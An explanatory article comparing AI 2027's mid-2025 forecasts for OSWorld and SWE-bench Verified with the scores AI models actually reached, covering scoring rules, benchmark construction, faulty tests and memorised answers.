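# AI 2027's benchmark targets for mid-2025 and the scores AI models reached

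## The forecast of April 2025 and how benchmark scores are counted

*AI 2027* is a forecast of AI development, told as a story that begins in mid-2025 and in which AI systems become better than any human at every task during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander wrote it, and Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Alexander, a blogger, turned the team's material into a narrative. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question) improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and from then on each generation helps to build the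 next.

*AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and was written in concrete detail so that readers could judge years later who had been right. Much of its opening chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", is still hard to mark right or wrong. In July 2025, an online tracker gave the scenario 100% accuracy up to then. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025), a forum post from that month, objected that the tracked statements were obvious, very general, or already true when the scenario was published. That left two numbers to check, both benchmark scores given in footnotes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, so anyone can test a new model on it and compare the result with those of older models.

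### The two footnotes

The forum edition of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast that agents which operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing would "score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks". OSWorld consists of about 360 short tasks on a Linux desktop, such as finding a folder or updating a spreadsheet, and a script checks the result of each. For comparison, *AI 2027* gives "38% for Operator", OpenAI's computer-using agent at the time, and "70% for a typical skilled non-expert human". The forecast was therefore that agents would go from a little over half of human performance to within five points of it.

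The other number is about programming. AI 2027 first makes a loose comparison, that coding agents would "move towards functioning like Devin", a commercial agent that then cost $500 a month. It then gives a specific forecast: "We forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified." SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed code passes tests the model has not seen. For this forecast, the footnote does not give what AI 2027 took to be the best score in April 2025, the score a human programmer would get, or the number of tries the agent has.

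Both footnotes are attached to sentences about what agents can do and how people use them. The OSWorld figure accompanies the claim that computer-using agents, though more advanced than Operator, "struggle to get widespread usage". The SWE-bench figure accompanies the claim that coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs and make substantial changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days. A later sentence sums up the chapter by describing agents as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and it has no score attached.

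The numbers still fit that line, but only loosely. An agent that scores 65% on short, basic tasks fails at about one in three, and few people would hand their shopping or their accounts to an assistant with that record. But agents could be just as unreliable as the story describes with a score of 55% or 75%, so the description could be right even if the forecast score was wrong. That is roughly what happened with coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) judged the description broadly accurate, but the best SWE-bench Verified score it credited for mid-2025 was 74.5%.

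### When the forecast fell due

The scenario gives only "mid 2025" as the date for these scores. In a comment under wingspan's post, Lifland explained that he had meant every metric to refer to the end of its period. The story splits each year into early, middle and late parts, so the middle part ends with August. He admitted that he had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading. There was some evidence of the intended date in the website's side panel, where the dates start at August 2025. The deadline is therefore 31 August 2025. This relies on a co-author's word, but he gave it before that date, and he said in the same comment that waiting until then would probably not change which way the evidence pointed.

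The choice of deadline matters a lot because the forecast covered such a short period. The end of June was 88 days after publication, and the end of August was 150. If an agent reached a target on 30 September, 180 days after publication, progress would have taken 1.2 times as long as forecast with the August deadline and about twice as long with the June one.

An extrapolation in wingspan's post has this problem. It starts from a guess that the two milestones might take six months instead of three, then doubles the length of the whole scenario, which moves the arrival of self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. With Lifland's date, AI 2027 allowed five months for the milestones. Taking six months would then lengthen the scenario by only a fifth and move self-improving AI from June 2027 to late 2027.

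The choice of cutoff date also affects how close the scores came to the targets, much more on OSWorld than on SWE-bench Verified. In mid-July the best OSWorld score that wingspan could find was 45.2%, about 20 points below the target, which is a clear miss if mid-2025 means the midpoint of the year. By 4 August the best score was 60%, a near miss, according to a count of all kinds of entries by S.K., a commenter in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. The comparison is rough because OSWorld's developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July. On SWE-bench Verified the extra weeks made almost no difference, since the leading score was 75% in mid-July and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, scored 74.9%.

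### Straight lines, modes and medians

AI 2027 says in general terms that its numbers for the first two years rely heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. It calls this part of the forecast substantially more grounded than what follows, because from 2027 on it expects AI systems to speed up AI research, which would make the old trend lines too low. The mid-2025 targets therefore test only whether an existing trend continued for another five months. An agent reaching 85% late does not rule out the feedback loop forecast for 2027, nor would reaching it on time have shown that the loop was coming.

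The footnotes contain no trend lines, but Aaron Staley, another commenter under wingspan's post, drew one that gives an idea of the method. Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model solved 33.4% of SWE-bench Verified in June 2024, 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025. That is a gain of about 3.6 points a month, and extending the line six more months gives roughly 84% at the end of August. So 85% was a plausible forecast in April.

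But a straight line cannot continue indefinitely on a test that stops at 100%, and the tasks still unsolved at high scores tend to be the hard ones. Lifland allowed for this on another benchmark, RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion paper to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, reasoning that benchmark scores often follow such curves.

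To understand how likely the authors thought their own story was, it helps to distinguish a forecast's mode, the single most likely year for an event, from its median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when something could happen soon but could also take very long. Say a forecaster gives 10% to the years up to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the decades after that. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%.

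The scenario depends on the arrival in 2027 of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. In April 2025 the median forecasts for this were later, at 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland, and a combined 2033 for three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch. However, 2027 was among the most likely years in all the models in Lifland and Jurkovic's paper. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which covers far more than coding, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists medians from the same month of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

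Alexander warned readers of this at the launch. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would be annoying, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That autumn, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the forecast with events. In the discussion under it, a co-author wrote that the story was faster than the team's median but close to most of their modes, which lay around 2027 or 2028.

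How far this excuses a late score is debatable. The same co-author described the scenario as the team's best guess about a world in which AGI arrives on the dates in the story. Someone whose own median date for AGI is several years later would then expect real scores to fall somewhat below the targets, and the team's most recent review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), does put real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. But the authors wrote "we forecast" in both footnotes, without conditions. A critic in the same discussion added that the predictions for 2025 were neither radical nor distant, so being off by a month or two doesn't show much foresight. That seems fair, since a five-month forecast ought to be close.

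Several participants also saw a flaw in building a story from the most likely next step each time. A step can come only so much sooner than expected, because it cannot take less than zero time, but it can come much later. A long series of such steps will therefore usually take longer than the sum of their most likely durations. The co-author replied that the team had not worked so mechanically, and had combined a sense of what was most likely at each point with a check that the whole course of events looked plausible. Lifland still had not settled the question in August 2026, when he said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had tried to write what was most likely on the important points, and that for dates one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. The flaw mostly affects the later chapters, since there was little time for delays to accumulate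 between April and August 2025.

### One model, several scores

AI 2027 gives a target of 85% but no rule for counting successes, and a model's score can depend heavily on that rule. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 bug reports. A model always fixes 60 of them, never fixes another 20, and has a 50% chance of fixing each of the remaining 20 on any attempt.

If the model submits one answer per task, it solves the 60 and, on average, ten of the coin-toss tasks, so its single-attempt score (pass@1) is 70%.

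Pass@4 gives the model four attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if at least one answer is right. Pass@k does the same with k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a coin-toss task and four attempts, that is 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 94%. The model solves about 19 of the 20 coin-toss tasks, and its pass@4 is 79%. But somebody has to run all four answers through the hidden tests to find the right one, and a programmer with a real bug has no hidden tests to run.

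A parallel-attempt score is closer to what a user would get. The model makes four attempts, but the system must then choose one to submit without seeing the hidden tests, for example by having a second model rate the candidates. If it chooses a right answer on 15 of the 19 coin-toss tasks where at least one of the four attempts is right, the score is 75%. Choosing at random would give 70%, the single-attempt score, and always choosing correctly would give 79%, the pass@k score, so a parallel-attempt score normally falls between the two.

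All of these figures also depend on the agent framework, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a bare framework, where the model can do little more than type commands, it might solve 63 of the 100 tasks at one attempt each. The same model might solve 70 in a framework that has a good search tool and runs the project's existing tests before submitting anything. This is a common reason a developer's reported score differs from the one on a public leaderboard. The developer tests its model in a framework that suits it, while the people who run the leaderboard may test every model in the same bare one.

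| Way of counting | Score of the same model |
|---|---|
| One answer per task, bare framework (public leaderboard) | 63% |
| One answer per task, developer's framework | 70% |
| Four attempts, system submits one, developer's framework | 75% |
| Four attempts, any correct answer counts, developer's framework | 79% |

Each figure in the example is legitimate, but each measures something slightly different. A comparison over time is misleading if it uses one method for the start of the period and another for the end. If someone uses 70% as the score for April and 75% for August, the model appears to have gained five points even though it hasn't changed.

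The actual scores in 2025 varied about as much. In the comments under wingspan's post, Staley listed three candidates for the best SWE-bench Verified result as of mid-July: 73% for a single attempt, 75% on the public leaderboard, and 80.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with parallel attempts. These scores were 12, 10 and about 5 points below the target, respectively.

The starting score was just as uncertain. When the scenario came out, the top leaderboard score was about 65%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with a single attempt and 70.3% with parallel attempts. Staley pointed out that the authors had predicted a gain of either about 15 points or more than 22, which are quite different forecasts, and said they should have stated which score they were counting from.

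The agent framework also affected scores. In a comment included in SE Gyges' piece, S.K. gives Claude Opus 4 a score of about 67% with a minimal agent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with a single attempt, and Staley noted that Opus did not outperform Sonnet on this test. The framework probably accounts for some of the five- or six-point gap.

In October a reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* asked why the leaderboard had stayed at 75% since June when developers were announcing scores above 80%. The post's author replied that the leaderboard uses the same set-up for all models, whereas companies use their own. This can explain only part of the gap, because the leaderboard also included entries from outside firms that used their own frameworks, such as Augment Agent v0, the leader in March. Parallel attempts explain much of the rest. Scores also took time to appear on the leaderboard. Staley estimated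 the delay after submission at about three weeks, so a score from late August could appear as late as the second half of September.

The main dispute in that discussion was whether parallel attempts should count towards the 85%. The post counted them, which put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% in late September, three points short. A critic objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts went into each answer (on another test the company had used up to 256), and that a result should not qualify if the computing costs more than a human would charge for the same work. The critic also suspected that Anthropic's scoring model, which chooses among the attempts, might work less well on projects outside the benchmark. Finally, the 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had never been on the leaderboard, so the authors had presumably not started from it. The reply was that benchmarks measure capability,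 not cost, and that no amount of money would have bought such a score before 2025.

The argument from the leaderboard looks weak in hindsight, because the AI Futures Project's own grading used a starting score of 72%, higher than any score on the leaderboard in April 2025. The objection about cost is a good one for judging whether agents were worth paying for, but weaker for judging what they could do. The footnote is about agents, and an agent may well try a task several times before submitting an answer, so there is a reasonable case for accepting parallel attempts if the starting score includes them too. There is no such case for pass@k, because only someone with the hidden tests would know which attempt to keep.

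## The 85 percent target on SWE-bench Verified

For the forecast to come true, an agent had to solve 425 (85%) of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by 31 August 2025. The best models that month solved about 375 (75%), with one attempt at each task. The top score rose to 81% in November and stayed there until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that scored 93.9%.

### One task from start to finish

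One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user noticed that SymPy's kernS function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)". The bug report consists of a title, three lines of code that reproduce the crash, the line of SymPy's code where it happened, and the error message. The message means that the function tried to use a variable, kern, before it had a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task because anyone who reads the report can tell what went wrong and what should happen instead.

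The model gets this text along with all of SymPy's code from before the repair. It has to find the function, work out why some inputs reach that line while kern is still empty, and change the code so that those inputs no longer cause a crash. It submits a patch, a file that lists which lines to delete and add.

A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group includes a test that SymPy's developers wrote when they fixed the bug, which checks that kernS returns the right expression for the text in the report. That test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The second group contains tests that passed before the repair and should still pass afterwards, so a model can't fix one function by breaking another. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

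The model doesn't have to reproduce the developers' solution, and nobody judges whether its code is tidy or easy to maintain. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches, though the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review.

The SymPy report is unusually short. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the original, larger benchmark, where the average report is 195 words long and the average project has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files. The developers' own fixes changed 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files, so a large part of the job is finding the code that needs to change.

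To collect the tasks, the team started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the ones that developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests with and without the repair and kept only the cases where the repair made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. Claude 2, the best model of 2023, solved 1.96% of them.

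Those early models could not search the code themselves. A search program picked out files by matching words in the report, and the model wrote its patch from those files alone. With one common limit on how much text the model received, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Agents can search for themselves, which helps to explain why the framework matters so much. OpenAI noted that on a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early framework and 28.3% in a later one.

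Many of the 2,294 tasks were also unfair. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the function print a warning in the exact words the developers had later agreed on, which the report didn't hint at. OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python programmers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three programmers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw in the description or the tests, which removed 68.3% of the tasks screened. OpenAI then took as many of the longer remaining tasks as it could and filled the set up to 500 at random. GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the old one.

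The programmers also estimated how long each repair would take someone familiar with the code. They put 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes and only 45 at more than an hour, which leaves 455 tasks, or 91%, at an hour or less. An agent could therefore reach 85% without solving any of the long tasks. AI 2027 attached its figure to a sentence about coding agents that sometimes save hours or even days of work, and a high score on such short repairs is weak evidence of that ability. The target was not necessarily low by human standards, since OpenAI expected a typical software engineer to score below 100%.

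### Where the count started

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one attempt and 70.3% with parallel attempts, and the top leaderboard entry scored 65.4%. These were the obvious candidates for the starting score, but the AI Futures Project used 72% in its early 2026 grading.

The 72% figure is very probably the score of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a forecasting survey, lists the best score as 55.0% at the time of the forecasts and 71.7% after o3. No other score from before April 2025 is as close to 72%.

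Counting from 72%, the authors expected a gain of 13 points in five months, against almost 23 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score.

The AI Futures Project named its starting score of 72% only after it knew the result, which is a reasonable ground for distrust. It probably had 72% in mind all along, though, because any of the other possible starting scores would make its forecast look better. By its own account, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points where it had forecast 13. If it had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score, it could have claimed 12.6 of the 22.7 points forecast, because GPT-5 reached 74.9%.

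A starting score of 72% also casts doubt on the trend line that made 85% look plausible. Aaron Staley drew that line through successive versions of Claude Sonnet. In another comment under wingspan's post, he added the next version, Claude Sonnet 4, whose score of 72.7% in May 2025 fell almost exactly on the line. But all of these points come from one company, Anthropic, and in February 2025 its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still nine points behind the score that OpenAI had announced for o3 two months earlier. The steep part of the line therefore partly reflects Anthropic catching up. If the two companies measured in comparable ways, the best single-attempt score from any developer rose by only about one point between December and May.

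Someone looking at the whole field in April 2025 might still have expected a large jump. The best score had just risen from 55.0% to 71.7% within a few months, and another gain of that size would have taken it past 85%. The best score passed 85% seven months after the deadline.

### The scores since May 2025

The table lists the leading scores that developers published from May 2025 to April 2026. Most 2025 figures come from the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and the discussions under wingspan's post and *Checking in on AI-2027*. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and a comparison chart in Kaviani's *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro*, an announcement for users of an Amazon programming tool. A dash means these sources give no score of that kind.

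| Announced | Model | One attempt per task | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | – | 79.4% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | about 80% (probably) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 82% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | – |
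| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | – |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | – |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | – |

*Checking in on AI-2027* reports 80% for Opus 4.1 in August, while the AI Futures Project reports 74.5%. The higher number is most likely a parallel-attempt score, because Anthropic's two models from May had scored 80.2% and 79.4% with parallel attempts.

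The AI Futures Project named Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best score for mid-2025, although GPT-5 scored 74.9% the same month. It did not explain in its grading why it left GPT-5 out. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is worth 0.2 points, so the gap equals two tasks and does not affect the verdict. The decimals are also not very reliable. A single run through all 500 tasks can produce 74.4% or 74.6%, but not 74.5% or 74.9%, so each developer must have either averaged several runs or left some tasks out.

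Leaving tasks out is not unusual. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch tests models on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its computers. If a model solves 74.9% of those 484 and would fail the other 16, its score on the full set is 72.5%. The choice of tasks can therefore change a score by more than the 0.4 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

### Was 85 percent reached with several attempts?

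Parallel attempts brought mid-2025 scores much closer to the target. They added 8 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and 7.5 to Claude Sonnet 4's, though critics objected to the undisclosed number of attempts and the possible cost.

SWE-bench's main leaderboard accepts all sorts of systems, including some that make several attempts and review the results before submitting one. The organisers run a separate list, called Bash Only, for comparing the models themselves. Requiring single attempts for the 85% target is therefore stricter than the public leaderboard's rule when AI 2027 came out. That strengthens the case for allowing parallel attempts and using a starting score of 70.3%, or whatever o3 would have scored under the same rule.

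Some readers went further and cited codex-1, the model behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which scored 83.86% at pass@8 in May 2025. One of them argued in July that an agent can presumably try again when it fails, and another replied that the model can't identify which of its eight answers is right. At least one prediction market on the benchmark also excluded pass@k scores.

The reply is convincing, and pass@k has another problem as a measure for a forecast, because the score can only rise with more attempts. With one attempt per task, codex-1 solved about 73%, and with eight it was a little over a percentage point short of the target. OpenAI might well have passed 85% with 16 or 32 attempts, without improving the model. A target with no limit on attempts would hardly be a forecast of the model's ability.

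The codex-1 figures are more useful as evidence about reliability. The 11-point gap between one attempt and eight means that the model could solve at least a tenth of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. It failed another 16% on all eight attempts. A better method of choosing among answers could have helped with the first group but not with the second, where the model had no correct answer to choose.

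The forecast was too high under all of these rules. On 31 August 2025, the best single-attempt score and the top leaderboard score were both about 50 tasks short of 85%. The best score with parallel attempts was 24 tasks short, and the pass@8 score was about six short. An earlier deadline, such as the end of June, wouldn't change the result. Neither would an extra month, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 82% with parallel attempts at the end of September.

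### A winter at 81 percent

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% with a single attempt in November 2025, six points more than GPT-5 in August. That was still the best score at the end of the year. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey review had expected 88%. Progress on the benchmark then stopped for more than four months. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. Both were within two tasks of Opus 4.5's score.

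Progress with parallel attempts had begun to slow earlier. A critic in the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that Anthropic's best score of this kind had risen by only 1.8 points between May and September. He estimated that at that rate it would take almost seven more months to reach 85%. He was extrapolating from two scores, but seven months from the end of September was late April 2026, so his estimate was off by only a few weeks.

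In the table, a model's score with several attempts per task gave a fair idea of what the next generation could score with one, though the next generation was taking longer to arrive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed several attempts to reach 70.3% in February 2025, and three months later Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with one. Sonnet 4 needed several attempts to reach 80.2%, and it took six months for a model to match that with one.

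An agent may have passed 85% in this period without anyone publishing the result. Opus 4.5 was 4.1 points short with one attempt, and parallel attempts had raised earlier models' scores by about twice that much. The gain probably shrinks as fewer solvable tasks remain, so this is a guess, and it can't settle a forecast about published scores.

In July 2025, Staley already suspected that the remaining tasks were quite difficult, because Anthropic's larger model, Opus, did no better on them than Sonnet, and codex-1 barely improved on o3. Others believed that faulty tests made a high score impossible. One commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had left an analysis of SWE-bench Verified scores unpublished because it seemed clear to him that they would level off well below 100%. He had not been sure that a score of 93.9% was possible.

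### The first scores above the target

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which appears to be the first published score of 85% or more. Anthropic ran the model through the benchmark five times and averaged the results, rather than letting the system pick the best of several parallel attempts. The score therefore exceeds the target by almost nine points even under the strictest counting rule.

The model's score also shows that it solved at least 14 of the 45 tasks that take more than an hour, on average, because solving all 455 shorter tasks would have given it only 91%.

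Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February 2026, but when the company published its results on 7 April, it gave access only to selected partners, for defending important software against attacks. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting security holes for a general release. Few outsiders could therefore check the score, and R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) cautioned that all the figures were Anthropic's own and had not been independently verified.

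Some evidence, all of it from the developer, Anthropic, still supports Mythos Preview's 93.9% score. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger repairs, the model scored 77.8%, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6. A gain of 24 points on a different set of tasks would be unlikely if the 93.9% came from some quirk of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic also looked for memorised answers, and Mythos Preview kept most of its lead after the company removed the suspicious tasks.

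The doubt matters little for the date, because another Anthropic model scored above the target nine days later. Claude Opus 4.7, released to the public on 16 April, scored 87.6% according to the chart on Kaviani's page, presumably with single attempts like the other models on the chart. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes it as an upgrade that Anthropic itself ranked below Mythos Preview. The score is again Anthropic's own, but this time any customer could run the benchmark to check it.

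A model reached the target on 7 April 2026 if announcements count, seven months and a week after the deadline, or on 16 April if only models on general release count. The announcement date matches the forecast better if AI 2027 did start from o3, because it would then have used an announced score too. The footnote forecast a score for "mid-2025 agents" and did not say that the public had to have access to them. The general-release date is more relevant to readers who want to know when people could use such an agent.

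### A jump instead of a line

The best single-attempt score rose 13 points between November 2025 and April 2026, all with one announcement. AI 2027 had forecast the same gain, from 72% to 85%, for April to August 2025. Both periods lasted about five months, counting the months when the score stood still. The forecast pace was therefore possible, even at the top of the scale, where most people expected slower progress, but the gain came later than AI 2027 had forecast.

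A comment under wingspan's post asked whether progress on these benchmarks is smooth or comes in steps. Progress looked smooth for Claude Sonnet up to May 2025, but the best score from any developer rose in steps, with o3 in December 2024, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and very little in between. The accuracy of a forecast for a particular month therefore depends on whether a strong model happens to come out just before or just after it. If Anthropic had published its Mythos Preview results a month earlier or later, the date in this section would have moved by a month, even though the technology was improving at the same rate.

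The commenter who had expected scores to level off tried to express the April increase in working time. He used the time stamps on the developers' own changes to estimate how long each task takes a person, and from this he estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. His result was 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. These numbers are very shaky, because OpenAI estimates that only 45 of the tasks take longer than an hour, so the benchmark offers almost no evidence of how a model performs on a 34-hour task. He also warned that the results could be almost anything as long as nobody knew the highest score possible on the benchmark.

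The April score of 93.9% is the highest that these sources report, and it leaves only about 30 of the 500 tasks unsolved. The record may be somewhat higher by now. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the website DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic has since released two successors to Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and, for general use, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI, which put the 500 tasks together, had stopped using them to test its models by April, so Anthropic's comparison from that month has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

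## Whether flawed tests held SWE-bench Verified scores below 85 percent

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs, which lowers scores, and models have seen some of the answers during training, which raises them. If enough tests were faulty, no agent could have reached 85% in 2025, and we could learn little about AI from the missed forecast. The evidence suggests that faulty tests lowered the scores of the best models of August 2025 by a few points, but those models were ten points short of 85%.

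### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

The best score had risen by only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team checked any fault that even one of them flagged.

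The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests were too narrow because they checked for details the task description doesn't require. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for Pylint's diagrams to show the type hints in the code. The developers' solution included a new function, get_annotation, which the tests import by name. A model that solves the problem without using that function name fails before the tests start.

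In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide because they also checked things the task description didn't ask for. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in the function nthroot_mod with a single pull request. The benchmark's description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

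OpenAI's screening in 2024 was meant to remove exactly this kind of task, so such faults are evidently easy to miss.

### A ceiling of 84 percent

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest attempt could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, seven tasks short of the target of 425.

Flawed tests would not excuse much of the miss. The best models solved about 375 tasks in August 2025, so they must have failed at least 43 tasks that had fair tests. Solving those 43 as well would have raised their score to 83.6%, close enough to the forecast of 85% that few people would have objected.

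The audit does show how ambitious the forecast was. If o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, an agent that also solved them needed 63 of the 138 audited tasks to reach 85%, and only 56 of those 138 had no serious fault. AI 2027 was in effect predicting that within five months agents would solve every remaining fair task and seven with serious faults. It was published ten months before the audit, so it could hardly have taken this into account.

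Scores from the following winter fit a ceiling better. The three models that stalled near 81% each solved about 404 tasks, only 14 below the supposed maximum. They came from two companies, so their similar scores suggest that the test may have limited them.

However, the ceiling isn't strict. OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and a test that rejects many correct repairs will still accept some. OpenAI concedes that a model might come up with the name get_annotation by itself. A model told about only one of the three bugs in nthroot_mod could also fix them all by rewriting the function thoroughly.

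OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. It doesn't say whether these are among the 82. If they all are, the ceiling rises to at least 449 tasks, or about 90%.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 (35%) to be faulty. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved, the figure rises to 10%, which would still allow an agent to score 90%.

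Epoch AI found a lower rate of faults than OpenAI did, which is odd because it looked at tasks that every leading entry had failed. Its reviewers were not lenient. They rejected one task because the bug report mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI examined more than three times as many tasks and had at least six people review each, so its count of faults is probably more complete.

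Epoch AI has better evidence on whether models can pass the tasks despite their flaws. In its review of the 2025 forecasting survey, it doubted that faulty tasks had held scores near 80%, because the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. No single model scored that high, since the figure pools the successes of all of them, much as pass@k pools several attempts. Although that would make it a poor measure of any one agent, it is a good measure of the highest score possible, because it counts every task that at least one model has passed.

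According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, models on the public leaderboard have solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out of its runs. If the 87% refers to the other 484 tasks, models had together passed about 432 of the 500, or 86%. The target was therefore attainable, but with only seven tasks to spare. A single agent would have had to solve, in one attempt, nearly every task that any of these models had solved.

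It is still unclear how many points the August 2025 models lost to faulty tests. They needed to pass 50 more tasks to reach the target, and with fair tests they might have passed some of the 82 tasks. METR's study of whether project maintainers would accept the agents' work provides a small but direct check. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and they considered a patch valid for only one of those tasks. At that rate, an August model would have passed about five of the 125 tasks it failed if the tests had been fair, adding one percentage point to its score. With so few cases the true rate could be several times higher, but even four times the rate would add only about four points.

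METR's result and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things, so both could be right. OpenAI counted tests that would reject a correct repair if a model wrote one. On hard tasks the model's repair is often wrong anyway, and in those cases an unfair test doesn't lower its score. METR's sample also covers only three of the twelve projects and excludes the two largest, Django and SymPy.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, next to the same estimate of 5–10%.

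### Memorised answers

A model trained on the developers' fix can pass even an unfair test by reproducing the behavior the test checks for. Models may often have had such training. All twelve projects are public and popular. Nearly half of the tasks come from one of them, the web framework Django, and half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain concluded that the training data of all current models probably included the code, its later changes and even the bug reports.

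*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs that models had memorized the benchmark by giving them only the project's name and the text of the bug report, then asking which file needed changing. The most accurate model named a correct file 76% of the time, though it saw no file names from the project except any mentioned in the report. On 245 similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53%.

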